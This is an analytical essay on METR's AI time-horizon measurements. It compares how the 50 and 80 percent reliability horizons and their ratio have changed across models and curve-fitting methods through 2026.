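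The tasks matter more here than the software that runs them. METR changed both at once, but it also tested their effects on the 50 percent horizon separately for a few models. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57. On the old tasks, the new software made more difference, lowering o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation in the runs. It thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

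Joining the two suites into a single series back to 2019 would be misleading, because the median ratio for these six models is 4.8 on the old suite and about 6 on the new one. A series that combined Claude 3.7 Sonnet's old result with GPT-5.2's new one would show the ratio nearly doubling, from 3.7 to 7.2. On the new suite (TH1.1) alone, it rose from 6.0 to 7.2.

### The correction of March 2026

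On 3 March 2026 METR corrected what it called a regularization mistake in its measurements. Regularization adds a penalty to curve fitting to discourage extreme results. In a logistic regression, the penalty usually pulls the slope toward zero. This keeps a few unusual tasks from making the curve far too steep, but too strong a penalty makes the curve flatter than the data warrant.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows the effect on both horizons, because METR had published its result eleven days earlier and Wikipedia preserves both versions.

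| Claude Opus 4.6 on TH1.1 | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Gap ratio (arithmetic) | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3 March 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 | 0.37 |
| After | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 0.41 |

The 50 percent horizon fell by 17 percent and the 80 percent horizon rose by 11 percent, so the ratio between them dropped by a quarter with no new runs. The corrected curve is steeper than the old one and crosses it at tasks that take humans about 2 hours 40 minutes, where both predict a 71 percent success rate. It predicts less success on longer tasks, which shortens the 50 percent horizon, and more success on shorter tasks, which lengthens the 80 percent horizon.

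METR's March note on modelling assumptions puts the reduction for recent models at up to 20 percent, so the correction probably narrowed the gap for other recent models as well. In April, Lee described Opus 4.6's 12 hours as twice GPT-5.2's estimate, which suggests that GPT-5.2's corrected figure is about six hours rather than the 6 hours 34 minutes in the table. If the correction lowered the other three models' ratios in the same proportion as Opus 4.6's, Claude Opus 4.5 would fall from 7.6 to 5.7, GPT-5.2 from 7.2 to 5.3 and GPT-5.3-Codex from 8.3 to 6.2. Opus 4.6 would then be the only TH1.1 model of late 2025 or early 2026 with a gap clearly wider than in earlier years. The other three ratios probably fell by less, though, because Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of the four.

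### Claude Mythos Preview

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next record-holder. It put the model's 50 percent horizon at 16 hours or more, and noted on its chart the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The 80 percent horizon is well within the tasks' range. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at four hours on METR's 80 percent chart.

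Mythos Preview has an 80 percent horizon of about four hours, up from 1 hour 10 minutes for the previous frontier model. This is the largest jump in the 80 percent horizon between successive frontier models since o3. The fastest forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had the horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's post took GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against that forecast. The best measured 80 percent horizon at the end of 2025 was GPT-5.2's 55 minutes, and Mythos Preview reached about four hours within months.

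Did the gap narrow, then? With an 80 percent horizon of four hours, the answer depends on a 50 percent horizon that METR cannot pin down:

| If Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon is | its gap ratio is | which equals that of |
|---|---|---|
| 16 h | 4.0 | no earlier frontier model on TH1.1 |
| 20 h | 5.0 | o3 |
| 24 h | 6.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 41 h | 10.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 |

If the 50 percent horizon is under 41 hours, the gap is narrower than it was for Opus 4.6. It is narrower than it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a year earlier, only if the 50 percent horizon is under 24 hours, and METR's tasks cannot distinguish 20 hours from 30. Naam's figure of four hours for the 80 percent horizon is also a round number. If the true figure is nearer three hours, the 24-hour threshold falls to 18, and a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours gives a ratio of 5.3. There is decent evidence that the gap has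 returned to its usual ratio of about 5, but only weak evidence that it is narrower than ever before.

Even without a 50 percent horizon for Mythos Preview, the 80 percent horizons show how long it took for a later model to complete 80 percent of the time what an earlier model completed half the time. On TH1.1, o3's 80 percent horizon passed the 20-minute 50 percent horizon of the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet after six months. Gemini 3 Pro passed o1's 38 minutes after eleven months, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour after twelve. Mythos Preview passed o3's two hours after about a year and GPT-5's three and a half hours after well under a year. The lag grew during 2025, and its later shortening rests on one model, Mythos Preview.

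### The update of November 2026

METR responded to the 16-hour ceiling with the update by Kinniment and colleagues, which has longer tasks. The most specific report of the results is third-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account in The Information, a technology news site, that recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of such tasks keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

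The headline figure for GPT-6 Astra, a work week, is a single time horizon, but calculating the gap ratio requires both the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons. If the 50 percent horizon is 40 hours and the ratio is the usual 5, the 80 percent horizon is eight hours, twice that of Mythos Preview. If the ratio is as high as Opus 4.6's, the 80 percent horizon is just under four hours, which would mean no progress at 80 percent reliability since the spring.

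Even if both horizons were available from the new tasks, comparing them with earlier results would need care. The move from TH1.0 to TH1.1, which added 17 long tasks, changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio from 3.7 to 6.0. The November tasks differ more from the earlier ones, so a fair comparison requires running older models on them too. Longer tasks should help most with estimating the 50 percent horizon, because they are hard enough for the strongest agents to fail. They help less with the 80 percent horizon, which is 70 minutes or less for every model up to Opus 4.6, a range where METR already had plenty of tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include separate appendices on estimating task difficulty and on time horizon diagnostics, the two places where a spurious change in the gap would be easiest to catch.

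The update also includes two tasks, described by Newsroom America, that call for judgment and fit less easily on a success curve. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding, mathematics and METR's older suites. Both horizons in the tables above therefore describe the kind of work on which recent training has concentrated.

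## Fitting the two doubling times and comparing them

The gap ratio varies a lot between models, so a better test is to fit a trend to each horizon across many models and compare the doubling times. The fitting is simple, but several reasonable-looking choices can make the doubling times differ even if the gap has not changed.

### From a list of models to a doubling time

The steps are the same for either horizon, and they follow the method of Kwa and colleagues:

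1. Choose a set of models, normally the frontier models on one task suite, and list each one's release date and horizon.
2. Take the base-2 logarithm of each horizon, so that a rise of 1 means one doubling.
3. Fit a straight line of log horizon against release date by ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points.
4. Divide 1 by the slope of the line. The slope is in doublings per day, so the result is the number of days per doubling.

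In January 2026, TH1.1 included eleven frontier models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. The line fitted to their 50 percent horizons rises by 0.00767 doublings a day, which works out to one doubling every 130 days. This is close to the 130.8 days METR gives for models since 2023.

METR's January announcement gives no doubling times for the 80 percent horizon. The line fitted to the 80 percent horizons of the same eleven models rises by 0.00757 doublings a day, which works out to one doubling every 132 days. Because the older 80 percent horizons are rounded, the true doubling time could be anywhere from 128 to 135 days.

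### Choices that can create a false difference

Which models count as frontier depends on whether the horizon is 50 or 80 percent. GPT-5 took the 50 percent record from Grok 4 in August 2025, but tdo noted that o3 and Claude Opus 4 had shared the previous 80 percent record. On TH1.1, the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 both set 50 percent records but never led at 80 percent.

Between o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the 80 percent horizon doubles every 110 days if the fit uses the models that led at 50 percent, and every 119 days if it uses the models that led at 80 percent (arithmetic). The difference comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose 80 percent horizon of about two minutes pulls down the early end of the line. The 50 percent horizon doubles every 105 days over the same period. The gap between the two doubling times is therefore 14 days if the leaders are picked separately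 for each horizon, and 5 days if the 50 percent leaders are used for both.

Joining two task suites causes another problem, because gap ratios are typically higher on TH1.1 than on TH1.0. The 50 percent doubling time is almost the same in METR's joined series back to 2019 (196.5 days) as in TH1.0 alone (195.8 days). In the 80 percent trend, however, the jump in the ratio between suites would by itself lengthen the doubling time by about a week, by my calculation. That is more than the three-day difference Kwa and colleagues found between the 50 and 80 percent doubling times.

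The results depend most on the start date and on whether the newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, is included. The next table gives new fits of both horizons on TH1.1 from three start dates, without and with Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 values are the ones METR published in February 2026, because the figures for most of the other models also predate the March correction.

| First model | Last model | 50 percent doubling time (arithmetic) | 80 percent doubling time (arithmetic) | Change in fitted gap ratio per year |
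|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Mar 2023 | GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | 128 days | 127 days | −2% |
| GPT-4, Mar 2023 | Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 123 days | 127 days | +6% |
| o1-preview, Sep 2024 | GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | 111 days | 107 days | −8% |
| o1-preview, Sep 2024 | Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 105 days | 110 days | +12% |
| o3, Apr 2025 | GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | 178 days | 238 days | +43% |
| o3, Apr 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 128 days | 220 days | +127% |

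In the two longer windows, adding Opus 4.6 turns a slight narrowing of the gap into a slight widening, so these fits are weak evidence for either trend.

The gap widens rapidly in the window starting with o3, whether or not Opus 4.6 is included. But o3 had the narrowest gap of any frontier model on TH1.1 up to that point, and a trend line for the ratio tends to rise when it starts at a low point. Starting the window seven months earlier, with o1-preview, removes nearly all of the widening.

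### Fitting the ratio directly

The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two doubling times overlap almost completely, but that does not settle whether the doubling times differ. For the eleven models from o1-preview to Opus 4.6, the interval is 90 to 126 days for the 50 percent horizon and 91 to 141 days for the 80 percent horizon (arithmetic).

Checking whether the confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to compare the two doubling times, because both are estimated from the same runs on the same tasks and can share errors. If a suite happens to contain unusually easy two-hour tasks, a strong model's 50 and 80 percent horizons can both come out too long. Kwa and colleagues found the same kind of shared error between models, and concluded that they could be more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

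A better method is to regress the base-2 logarithm of each model's gap ratio on its release date. If both fits use the same models, the slope of this line exactly equals the slope for the 50 percent horizon minus the slope for the 80 percent horizon. The estimate is therefore the same, but its uncertainty changes because errors that lengthen both horizons by the same factor cancel out of the ratio.

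For the eleven models, the standard error of the slope is 0.00073 doublings a day, compared with 0.00111 if the two horizons had independent errors (arithmetic). The ratio grows by 12 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from a 26 percent fall to a 70 percent rise. The direct method is therefore more precise, but its interval still includes both narrowing and widening.

Some errors push the two horizons in opposite directions. A curve that is too flat usually makes a strong model's 50 percent horizon too long and its 80 percent horizon too short. The ratio regression correctly includes all of this scatter, but it can't remove a bias that affects only the newest models, whose ratios would rise together and look like a trend.

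A more thorough analysis would use the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation many times on randomly redrawn data. Kwa and colleagues redrew task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times to get an interval for the 50 percent trend. To do the same for the gap, a researcher would draw one set of tasks for all the models, fit both horizons for each model, regress the log of their ratio on date, and repeat. The intervals METR publishes for individual models can't replace this, because METR calculates them separately, so they don't show how much of the error the models share. METR publishes its run data and analysis code.

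### The published doubling times

Three other sources add to the figures from METR and Kwa and colleagues. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) refitted the data for 18 AI models released between March 2023 and December 2025, using both METR's logistic curve and isotonic regression, which allows any shape as long as the success rate never rises as tasks take humans longer. A LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used a Bayesian model that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) fitted METR's 80 percent horizons from o1-preview onward in a footnote to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), which also reports results from AISI's own cybersecurity tasks.

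The table converts months to days at 30.4 days a month. Ranges in brackets are 95 percent intervals, and a dash means the source gives no figure.

| Source | Models and tasks | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, first version | TH1.0, 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days (171–249) | 213 days |
| Kwa and colleagues, current version | TH1.0, 2019 to 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 204 days |
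| METR, January 2026 | TH1.0, since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | – |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1.0, since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | – |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1.0, since 2024 | 109 days | – |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1.0 and TH1.1 joined, since 2019 | 196.5 days | – |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1.1, since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | – |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | – |
| Gulyas, logistic curve | 18 models, March 2023 to December 2025 | 121 days | 121 days |
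| Gulyas, isotonic curve | the same 18 models | 130 days | 111 days |
| *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* | TH1.1, one rate for both horizons | 131 days (113–155) | 131 days (113–155) |
| AISI | METR's frontier models since o1-preview, without Claude Mythos Preview | – | 128 days |
| AISI | the same, with Claude Mythos Preview | – | 122 days |
| AISI, November 2025 estimate | AISI's own cyber tasks | about 243 days | about 243 days |
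| AISI, February 2026 estimate | AISI's own cyber tasks, since late 2024 | – | 143 days |

Where a source fits both horizons with a logistic curve, the two doubling times are within three days of each other. AISI's early cyber estimate shows the same pattern, with a doubling time of eight months at both levels. The exception is Gulyas's isotonic fit, which gives doubling times of 111 days at 80 percent and 130 days at 50 percent. If sustained from March 2023 to December 2025, those rates would cut the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon by about 60 percent (calculated from the doubling times). The isotonic fit uses the same models and runs as the logistic fit, so this narrowing comes entirely from the shape of the curve.

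The Bayesian estimate cannot count as evidence that the horizons grow together, because its model assumes that the 80 percent horizon stays a fixed distance from the 50 percent horizon. With steady exponential growth, the average forecast for a one-month horizon on a task of typical difficulty is September 2028 at 50 percent and February 2029 at 80 percent. For a 125-year horizon, the dates are July and December 2032, so the delay is five months in both cases.

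### Why 89 days and 4.2 months do not show a widening gap

METR's doubling time of 89 days for the 50 percent horizon can't validly be compared with AISI's 4.2 months, or 128 days, for the 80 percent horizon, because the two figures cover different periods and different models. They are probably the recent figures a reader will find for each threshold, and comparing them would imply that the gap ratio multiplies by 2.4 every year.

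METR's figure covers releases from the start of 2024 to November 2025, so it includes GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose short horizons make the line steeper. AISI's figure starts with o1-preview, in September 2024, and runs into 2026. METR also calculated its 89-day figure before it corrected its curve fitting in March 2026, and AISI published after that.

Fitting both horizons to the same models removes most of the difference between their doubling times. For the nine frontier models on TH1.1 from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time works out to 96 days at 50 percent and 92 at 80 percent. Because of rounding, the 80 percent figure could be anywhere from 84 to 98 days, so we can't tell which horizon grew faster. For AISI's period, the table of refits gives 105 days at 50 percent and 110 at 80 percent, using models up to Opus 4.6.

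These refits do not exactly match the published figures. The 50 percent doubling time is a week longer than METR's 89 days, probably because METR counted a slightly different set of models. The 80 percent doubling time for AISI's period is 18 days shorter than AISI's. Choosing the models that led at 80 percent closes about half of that difference, and the March correction may account for some of the rest. METR notes that its mistake had lowered 80 percent horizons, especially for earlier models. Raising the early horizons more than the later ones makes the line less steep and the doubling time longer.

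### The dispute of February 2026

In response to METR's January update, the LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* argued that horizons were now growing tenfold a year. One commenter pointed out that the 80 percent chart instead showed stagnation after GPT-4, rapid growth as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and a return to the earlier, slower pace after o3. Another commenter called this "a big trend break", since the two horizons had previously grown together.

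The opposing view was that the newest 50 percent estimates were too high. One commenter reported a friend's argument that measurement noise was inflating them, since they were growing much faster than in the past. Another linked to a post by METR researcher Megan Kinniment and reported that METR staff thought the same about Opus 4.6, with a "Similar deal for other recent models". Her view appears in the thread only second-hand, but METR makes a similar case in detail in its March note on modelling assumptions.

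METR's horizons support parts of both readings. A line through o3 and GPT-5.2 gives a doubling time of 200 days for the 80 percent horizon and 140 for the 50 percent horizon (arithmetic). Extending both lines to February 2026 gives a prediction for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prediction from o3 and GPT-5.2 (arithmetic) | METR's estimate, February 2026 | After the March correction |
|---|---|---|---|
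| 50 percent horizon | 8 h 40 min | 14 h 30 min | 11 h 59 min |
| 80 percent horizon | 1 h 7 min | 1 h 3 min | 1 h 10 min |

The 80 percent horizon was almost exactly on its trend line, as a commenter observed on the day of the release. The 50 percent horizon was two thirds above its trend line, so the jump in the gap came from the estimate that METR staff distrusted. The correction removed a little under half of that excess.

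METR's March note gives a reason to doubt some of the rest. Estimates of human time are noisy, and the tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated, so a model that succeeds on them gets a 50 percent horizon that is too long. To try to correct for this, METR added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction made little difference to 50 percent horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, it gave a 50 percent horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, which lowers the gap ratio from 10.3 to 6. METR warns against relying on these numbers, since adding a similar amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

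The March note also has more general evidence that the two horizons grow together. METR compared its usual method, which fits a separate slope for each model, with one that gives every model the same slope and therefore the same ratio between the two horizons. The single slope predicted results on held-out task families better than any of the alternatives. With the current number of tasks, the differences in slope between models are apparently too noisy to improve predictions. That noise could still hide a small real change in the gap.

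However, noise in the 50 percent estimates can't explain why the 80 percent horizon slowed after o3. It rose from about 3 minutes to 24 in the seven months from o1-preview to o3, doubling every 72 days. From o3 to GPT-5.2, it doubled only about every 200 days. The 50 percent horizon also slowed, from doubling every 81 days to every 140. Both horizons slowed partly because o3 was unusually strong at both thresholds, which makes growth look fast before it and slow after it.

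### What later models did to each reading

The LessWrong post expressed reluctance to call a new trend until METR had measured the February models and the generation after them. The result for Opus 4.6 seemed to support a widening gap, but the result for Claude Mythos Preview then reversed much of the widening. The line through o3 and GPT-5.2, extended to April 2026, predicts an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 23 minutes. The estimate for Mythos Preview was about four hours, nearly three times as long. Adding it to the fit that starts with o3 shortens the 80 percent doubling time from 220 days to about 129 (calculated here). The apparent slowdown on the 80 percent chart depended on the chart ending in February.

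The noise explanation is harder to judge. If the newest 50 percent estimates were too high, the gap ratio should have returned to its usual level once better measurements arrived. The ratio for Mythos Preview is consistent with such a return, but the model's 50 percent horizon is only a lower bound.

In the fit from o1-preview onward, whether the gap has narrowed depends on Mythos Preview's exact 50 percent horizon, which is missing. With the model included, the 80 percent doubling time is about 103 days. If its 50 percent horizon is exactly 16 hours, the 50 percent doubling time is 104 days and the gap has narrowed slightly since September 2024. If the horizon is about 19 hours, the two doubling times are equal, and if it is longer, the gap has widened (arithmetic).

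AISI's calculation is less sensitive to Mythos Preview, which shortens its 80 percent doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. AISI also recalculated its own cyber trend for the period before Mythos Preview, leaving out each model in turn, and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, around a central estimate of 4.7. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth.

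## How the choice of curve changes the 80 percent horizon

Nearly all the doubling times above come from one kind of curve, a logistic with a separate slope for each model. Other curves fit the same runs about as well but give different horizons, and the 80 percent horizon can change more than the 50 percent one. For its March 2026 note, METR refitted 20 models with eleven alternative curves. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives shortened the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and lengthened the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. Both changes narrow the gap. If one curve produced both maximum changes, the gap ratio of Claude Opus 4.6 would drop from 10.3 to about 3.3.

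### How failures on easy tasks flatten the curve

METR's headline method picks the 50 percent horizon and the slope that make the observed results most probable. In effect, each failed run adds a penalty, which is larger when the curve gave a higher probability of success. A failure on a task at the agent's 50 percent horizon adds 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A failure on a trivial task, where the curve gave a 99.9 percent chance of success, adds 6.9, as much as ten failures at the 50 percent horizon.

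Agents occasionally fail trivial tasks. The curve has one slope for all task lengths, so it can only fit those failures better by being flatter everywhere. With a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, a slope of 0.6 predicts that an agent will complete 99.7 percent of one-minute tasks, while Opus 4.6's fitted slope of 0.41 predicts 98 percent. The flatter curve is a much better fit for an agent that fails one trivial task in fifty, but it also crosses 80 percent at a much shorter task length.

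METR showed the size of this effect by editing Opus 4.6's results so that every task under 15 minutes counted as a success. The edited results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50 percent horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. The 80 percent horizon almost doubles, to over two hours, and the gap ratio falls from 10.3 to below 4.5 (arithmetic). Most of what made Opus 4.6's gap look unusual therefore comes from failures on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. The edit probably overstates the distortion, because it removes even the failures that a well-fitting curve would predict. The failures are real and matter to anyone giving the agent short tasks, but they also lower the curve's predicted success rate on one-hour and two-hour tasks.

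Several of METR's alternatives are meant to limit this effect. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so no prediction exceeds 99.5 percent. METR based the figure loosely on human reliability research suggesting that people fail one in every 100 to 200 trivial tasks. Another alternative is the Weibull curve, which comes from the study of how long things survive and which Hamilton had already fitted to METR's data. Local linear regression assumes no fixed shape and fits a short line around each task length. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6. Except in the first row, the horizons come from dividing METR's noise-corrected figures by the percentage changes printed beside them.

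| Curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Gap ratio (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope (METR's headline method) | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
| The same, with a 99.5 percent ceiling | about 11 h 10 min | about 1 h 17 min | 8.8 |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | about 1 h 8 min | 9.9 |
| Local linear regression | – | about 1 h 7 min | – |
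| Logistic, one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 36 min | 5.2 |

The ceiling and the Weibull curve change little. What halves the ratio is forcing Opus 4.6 to share its slope with the other models.

A band of failures on longer tasks can distort the curve too. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in METR's original data. The model succeeded on almost 60 percent of tasks of one to two hours, give or take 15 points, yet METR put its 50 percent horizon at 59 minutes. It had solved no tasks of two to four hours, and those failures pulled the whole curve down until it passed below the plausible range of success rates for tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. There were only 14 tasks between one and four hours. A commenter on the post replied that the case for exponential growth doesn't rest on those few tasks, because six years of earlier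 data and replications on other benchmarks also support it. That is a fair defence of the growth trend, but it doesn't address the gap ratio, which depends on the shape of each model's curve.

If the straight line is the problem, a more flexible curve for each model could help. METR (2026) says in its note on limitations that a spline, a smooth curve built from several joined pieces, would be better in principle. Besides the shortage of tasks, it gives two practical reasons for not using one, which are that the method should be easy to understand and that the full analysis already takes about 300,000 logistic fits. METR tried separate splines in March, and they predicted new results no better than its existing method. It named local linear regression, the Weibull curve and most of the logistic versions as predicting about equally well, but did not name the isotonic curve that Gulyas used.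 That is some reason to give less weight to Gulyas's fit, the only published one in which the gap clearly narrows.

### One slope for every model

METR found that one shared slope predicts best by scoring each curve on results left out of its fit. For each model and each family of similar tasks, METR removed that model's attempts at the family, refitted the curve, and predicted the missing results. The shared slope had the lowest error on both of the scores METR used.

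METR reached that curve by trying a different penalty on the slopes. The one it removed in March had pulled every slope toward zero, for no good reason. Pulling each slope toward the average across all the models seemed more sensible, so METR tried that with increasing force. Predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, and they were best when all the slopes were identical.

Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the result on 26 AI models, including later ones than METR had used. They compared the two logistic versions on twelve measures, which combine four kinds of score with three ways of weighting the tasks. The version with a shared slope did better on all of them except a score for the 50 percent horizon that weights every task equally.

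One of the four scores tests only the 80 percent horizon, not the rest of the curve. It gives a penalty of 0.8 for every failure on a task shorter than the claimed horizon and 0.2 for every success on a longer one. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 percent of one-hour tasks. The average penalty per run on those tasks is 0.08 (0.8 × 0.1) if the claimed horizon is longer than an hour and 0.18 (0.2 × 0.9) if it is shorter, so the longer horizon scores better. If the agent succeeds on only 70 percent, the penalties are 0.24 and 0.14, and the shorter horizon scores better. The best score therefore goes to the horizon at which the success rate crosses 80 percent. Nguyen and Fithian averaged the score over levels from 75 to 85 percent to reduce noise, and the shared slope scored better than separate slopes under all three weightings.

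So the 80 percent horizons that METR publishes, which use a separate slope for each model, are on average worse predictions than those from a single slope. A single slope gives every model the same ratio of 50 percent horizon to 80 percent horizon, about 5.2 on METR's fit, whereas the published ratios vary, from 5.0 for o3 to 10.3 for Opus 4.6, for example. The single slope also gives Opus 4.6 a smaller ratio on the tasks that METR has kept private, about 85 percent of the suite. The ratio there is 5.3 with the single slope and about 8.4 with separate slopes (arithmetic).

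The shared slope's better predictions are strong evidence against reading much into any one model's ratio, but weaker evidence that the ratio has stayed constant, because a simplified curve can predict best even when the simplification is false. Suppose the true slope had drifted from 0.65 to 0.55 over three years, raising the gap ratio from 4.4 to 5.7, a widening of 30 percent. A shared slope of 0.6 would be off by at most 0.05 for any model. If the slope estimated separately for each model is typically off by 0.1, the shared slope would still predict better and the widening would go unnoticed. The scores are also averages over all the models, so a change in only the newest two or three would barely affect them.

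A fairer test would let the slope change steadily with release date. That would add one parameter for the whole set of models instead of one for each, so it would introduce much less noise. Neither METR's alternatives nor the four main versions Nguyen and Fithian describe include such a curve. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss mentions the idea in passing and doubts that it would change the results much, but he didn't test it. Until someone does, the shared slope only shows that the present data give no good reason to believe in a change.

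### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

A single slope still assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data, using a spline in which difficulty never decreases as tasks get longer. All 26 AI models share this spline, so it is estimated from all their runs, whereas METR's unsuccessful splines were each estimated from a single model's runs.

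They also fitted an item-response model, a tool from educational testing that estimates each pupil's ability and each exam question's difficulty together. Here the pupils are AI models and the questions are METR's 228 tasks. A task's difficulty is the spline's value for its human time, plus an adjustment for its family and another for the task itself. The model also accounts for repeated runs at one task tending to end the same way, so eight runs don't count as eight independent pieces of evidence.

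Both versions scored better than the shared-slope logistic on all twelve measures, and both show difficulty barely rising between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the improvement in fit comes from six AI models with 50 percent horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual models, the data can't distinguish the new curves from the old one, and for the strongest models the curves nearly coincide.

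A flat stretch can make the gap ratio widen and then narrow even if agents improve in the same way throughout. In an invented example, difficulty rises by one unit with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where each of the four doublings adds only a quarter of a unit. The odds of success halve with each unit of difficulty, so an agent's 80 percent point, where the odds are 4 to 1, is always two units easier than its 50 percent point.

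| 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 30 s | 4 |
| 8 min | 42 s | 11 |
| 32 min | 1 min | 32 |
| 1 h 4 min | 2 min | 32 |
| 1 h 31 min | 8 min | 11 |
| 2 h 8 min | 32 min | 4 |
| 8 h 32 min | 2 h 8 min | 4 |

The ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon is 4 when both points are below the flat stretch or both are above it. Within the stretch, a fixed step in difficulty covers a great deal of human time. When the agent's 50 percent horizon doubles from 1 hour 4 minutes to 2 hours 8 minutes, its 80 percent horizon jumps from 2 minutes to 32. That step alone looks like a dramatic gain in reliability, but the agent has only become two units better at everything since the 32-minute row. The example is exaggerated, and no real model has a ratio near 32, partly because METR's straight line averages over the flat part.

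This could in principle explain the rise and fall of the ratio between late 2025 and spring 2026. No source makes that claim, so the comparison below is an inference from METR's published horizons on TH1.1.

| Model | 80 percent horizon | 50 percent horizon | What the flat stretch predicts | Published gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024) | 2 min | 20 min | wide | 7.8–13.7 |
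| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 min | 1 h | wide | 6.0 |
| o3 | 24 min | 2 h 1 min | wide | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 min | 5 h 20 min | normal | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 h 10 min | 11 h 59 min | normal | 10.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 4 h | at least 16 h | normal | at least about 4 |

The prediction fails for Opus 4.6 and o3. Opus 4.6 had both horizons well past 30 minutes, yet its gap was the widest of the recent models. o3 had its 80 percent horizon inside the flat stretch and its 50 percent horizon beyond it, yet its gap was the narrowest until Mythos Preview. Opus 4.5 fits only partly. On the old suite, TH1.0, its 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes, just inside the stretch, and its ratio was 10.7. On the new suite, TH1.1, both horizons are past the stretch and the ratio is lower, but the tasks also changed, so the fall could have other causes. Mythos Preview's ratio fits the prediction,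 but it would also fit if the earlier widening had been noise. The flat stretch seems to explain the wide gap of the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than it explains anything in 2026.

The choice of curve may have an indirect effect. If difficulty is nearly the same from 2 to 30 minutes, a straight line through that range makes the two-minute tasks look easier than they are. A strong agent would then fail more of them than the line predicts, and failures on short tasks flatten METR's headline curve. This is also an inference, and Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, which suggests that the effect is small.

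The same problem could arise among the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than METR's current maximum of about 30 hours should follow the straight line, and they sketch a hypothetical conversion with a new flat part among tasks longer than a day. A flat part there would widen the ratio between the two horizons as soon as the strongest agents' 50 percent horizons reached it. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added longer tasks and has an appendix on what it calls the MCI modelling method, so its horizons may come from a different kind of curve. An 80 percent horizon from that update should be compared with an older one only after METR has refitted the older model in the same way.

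### A typical task or a random one

Moss makes a more drastic claim, that METR's 80 percent horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. His argument starts from how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In his Bayesian model, a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for an AI as a task 4.7 times as long.

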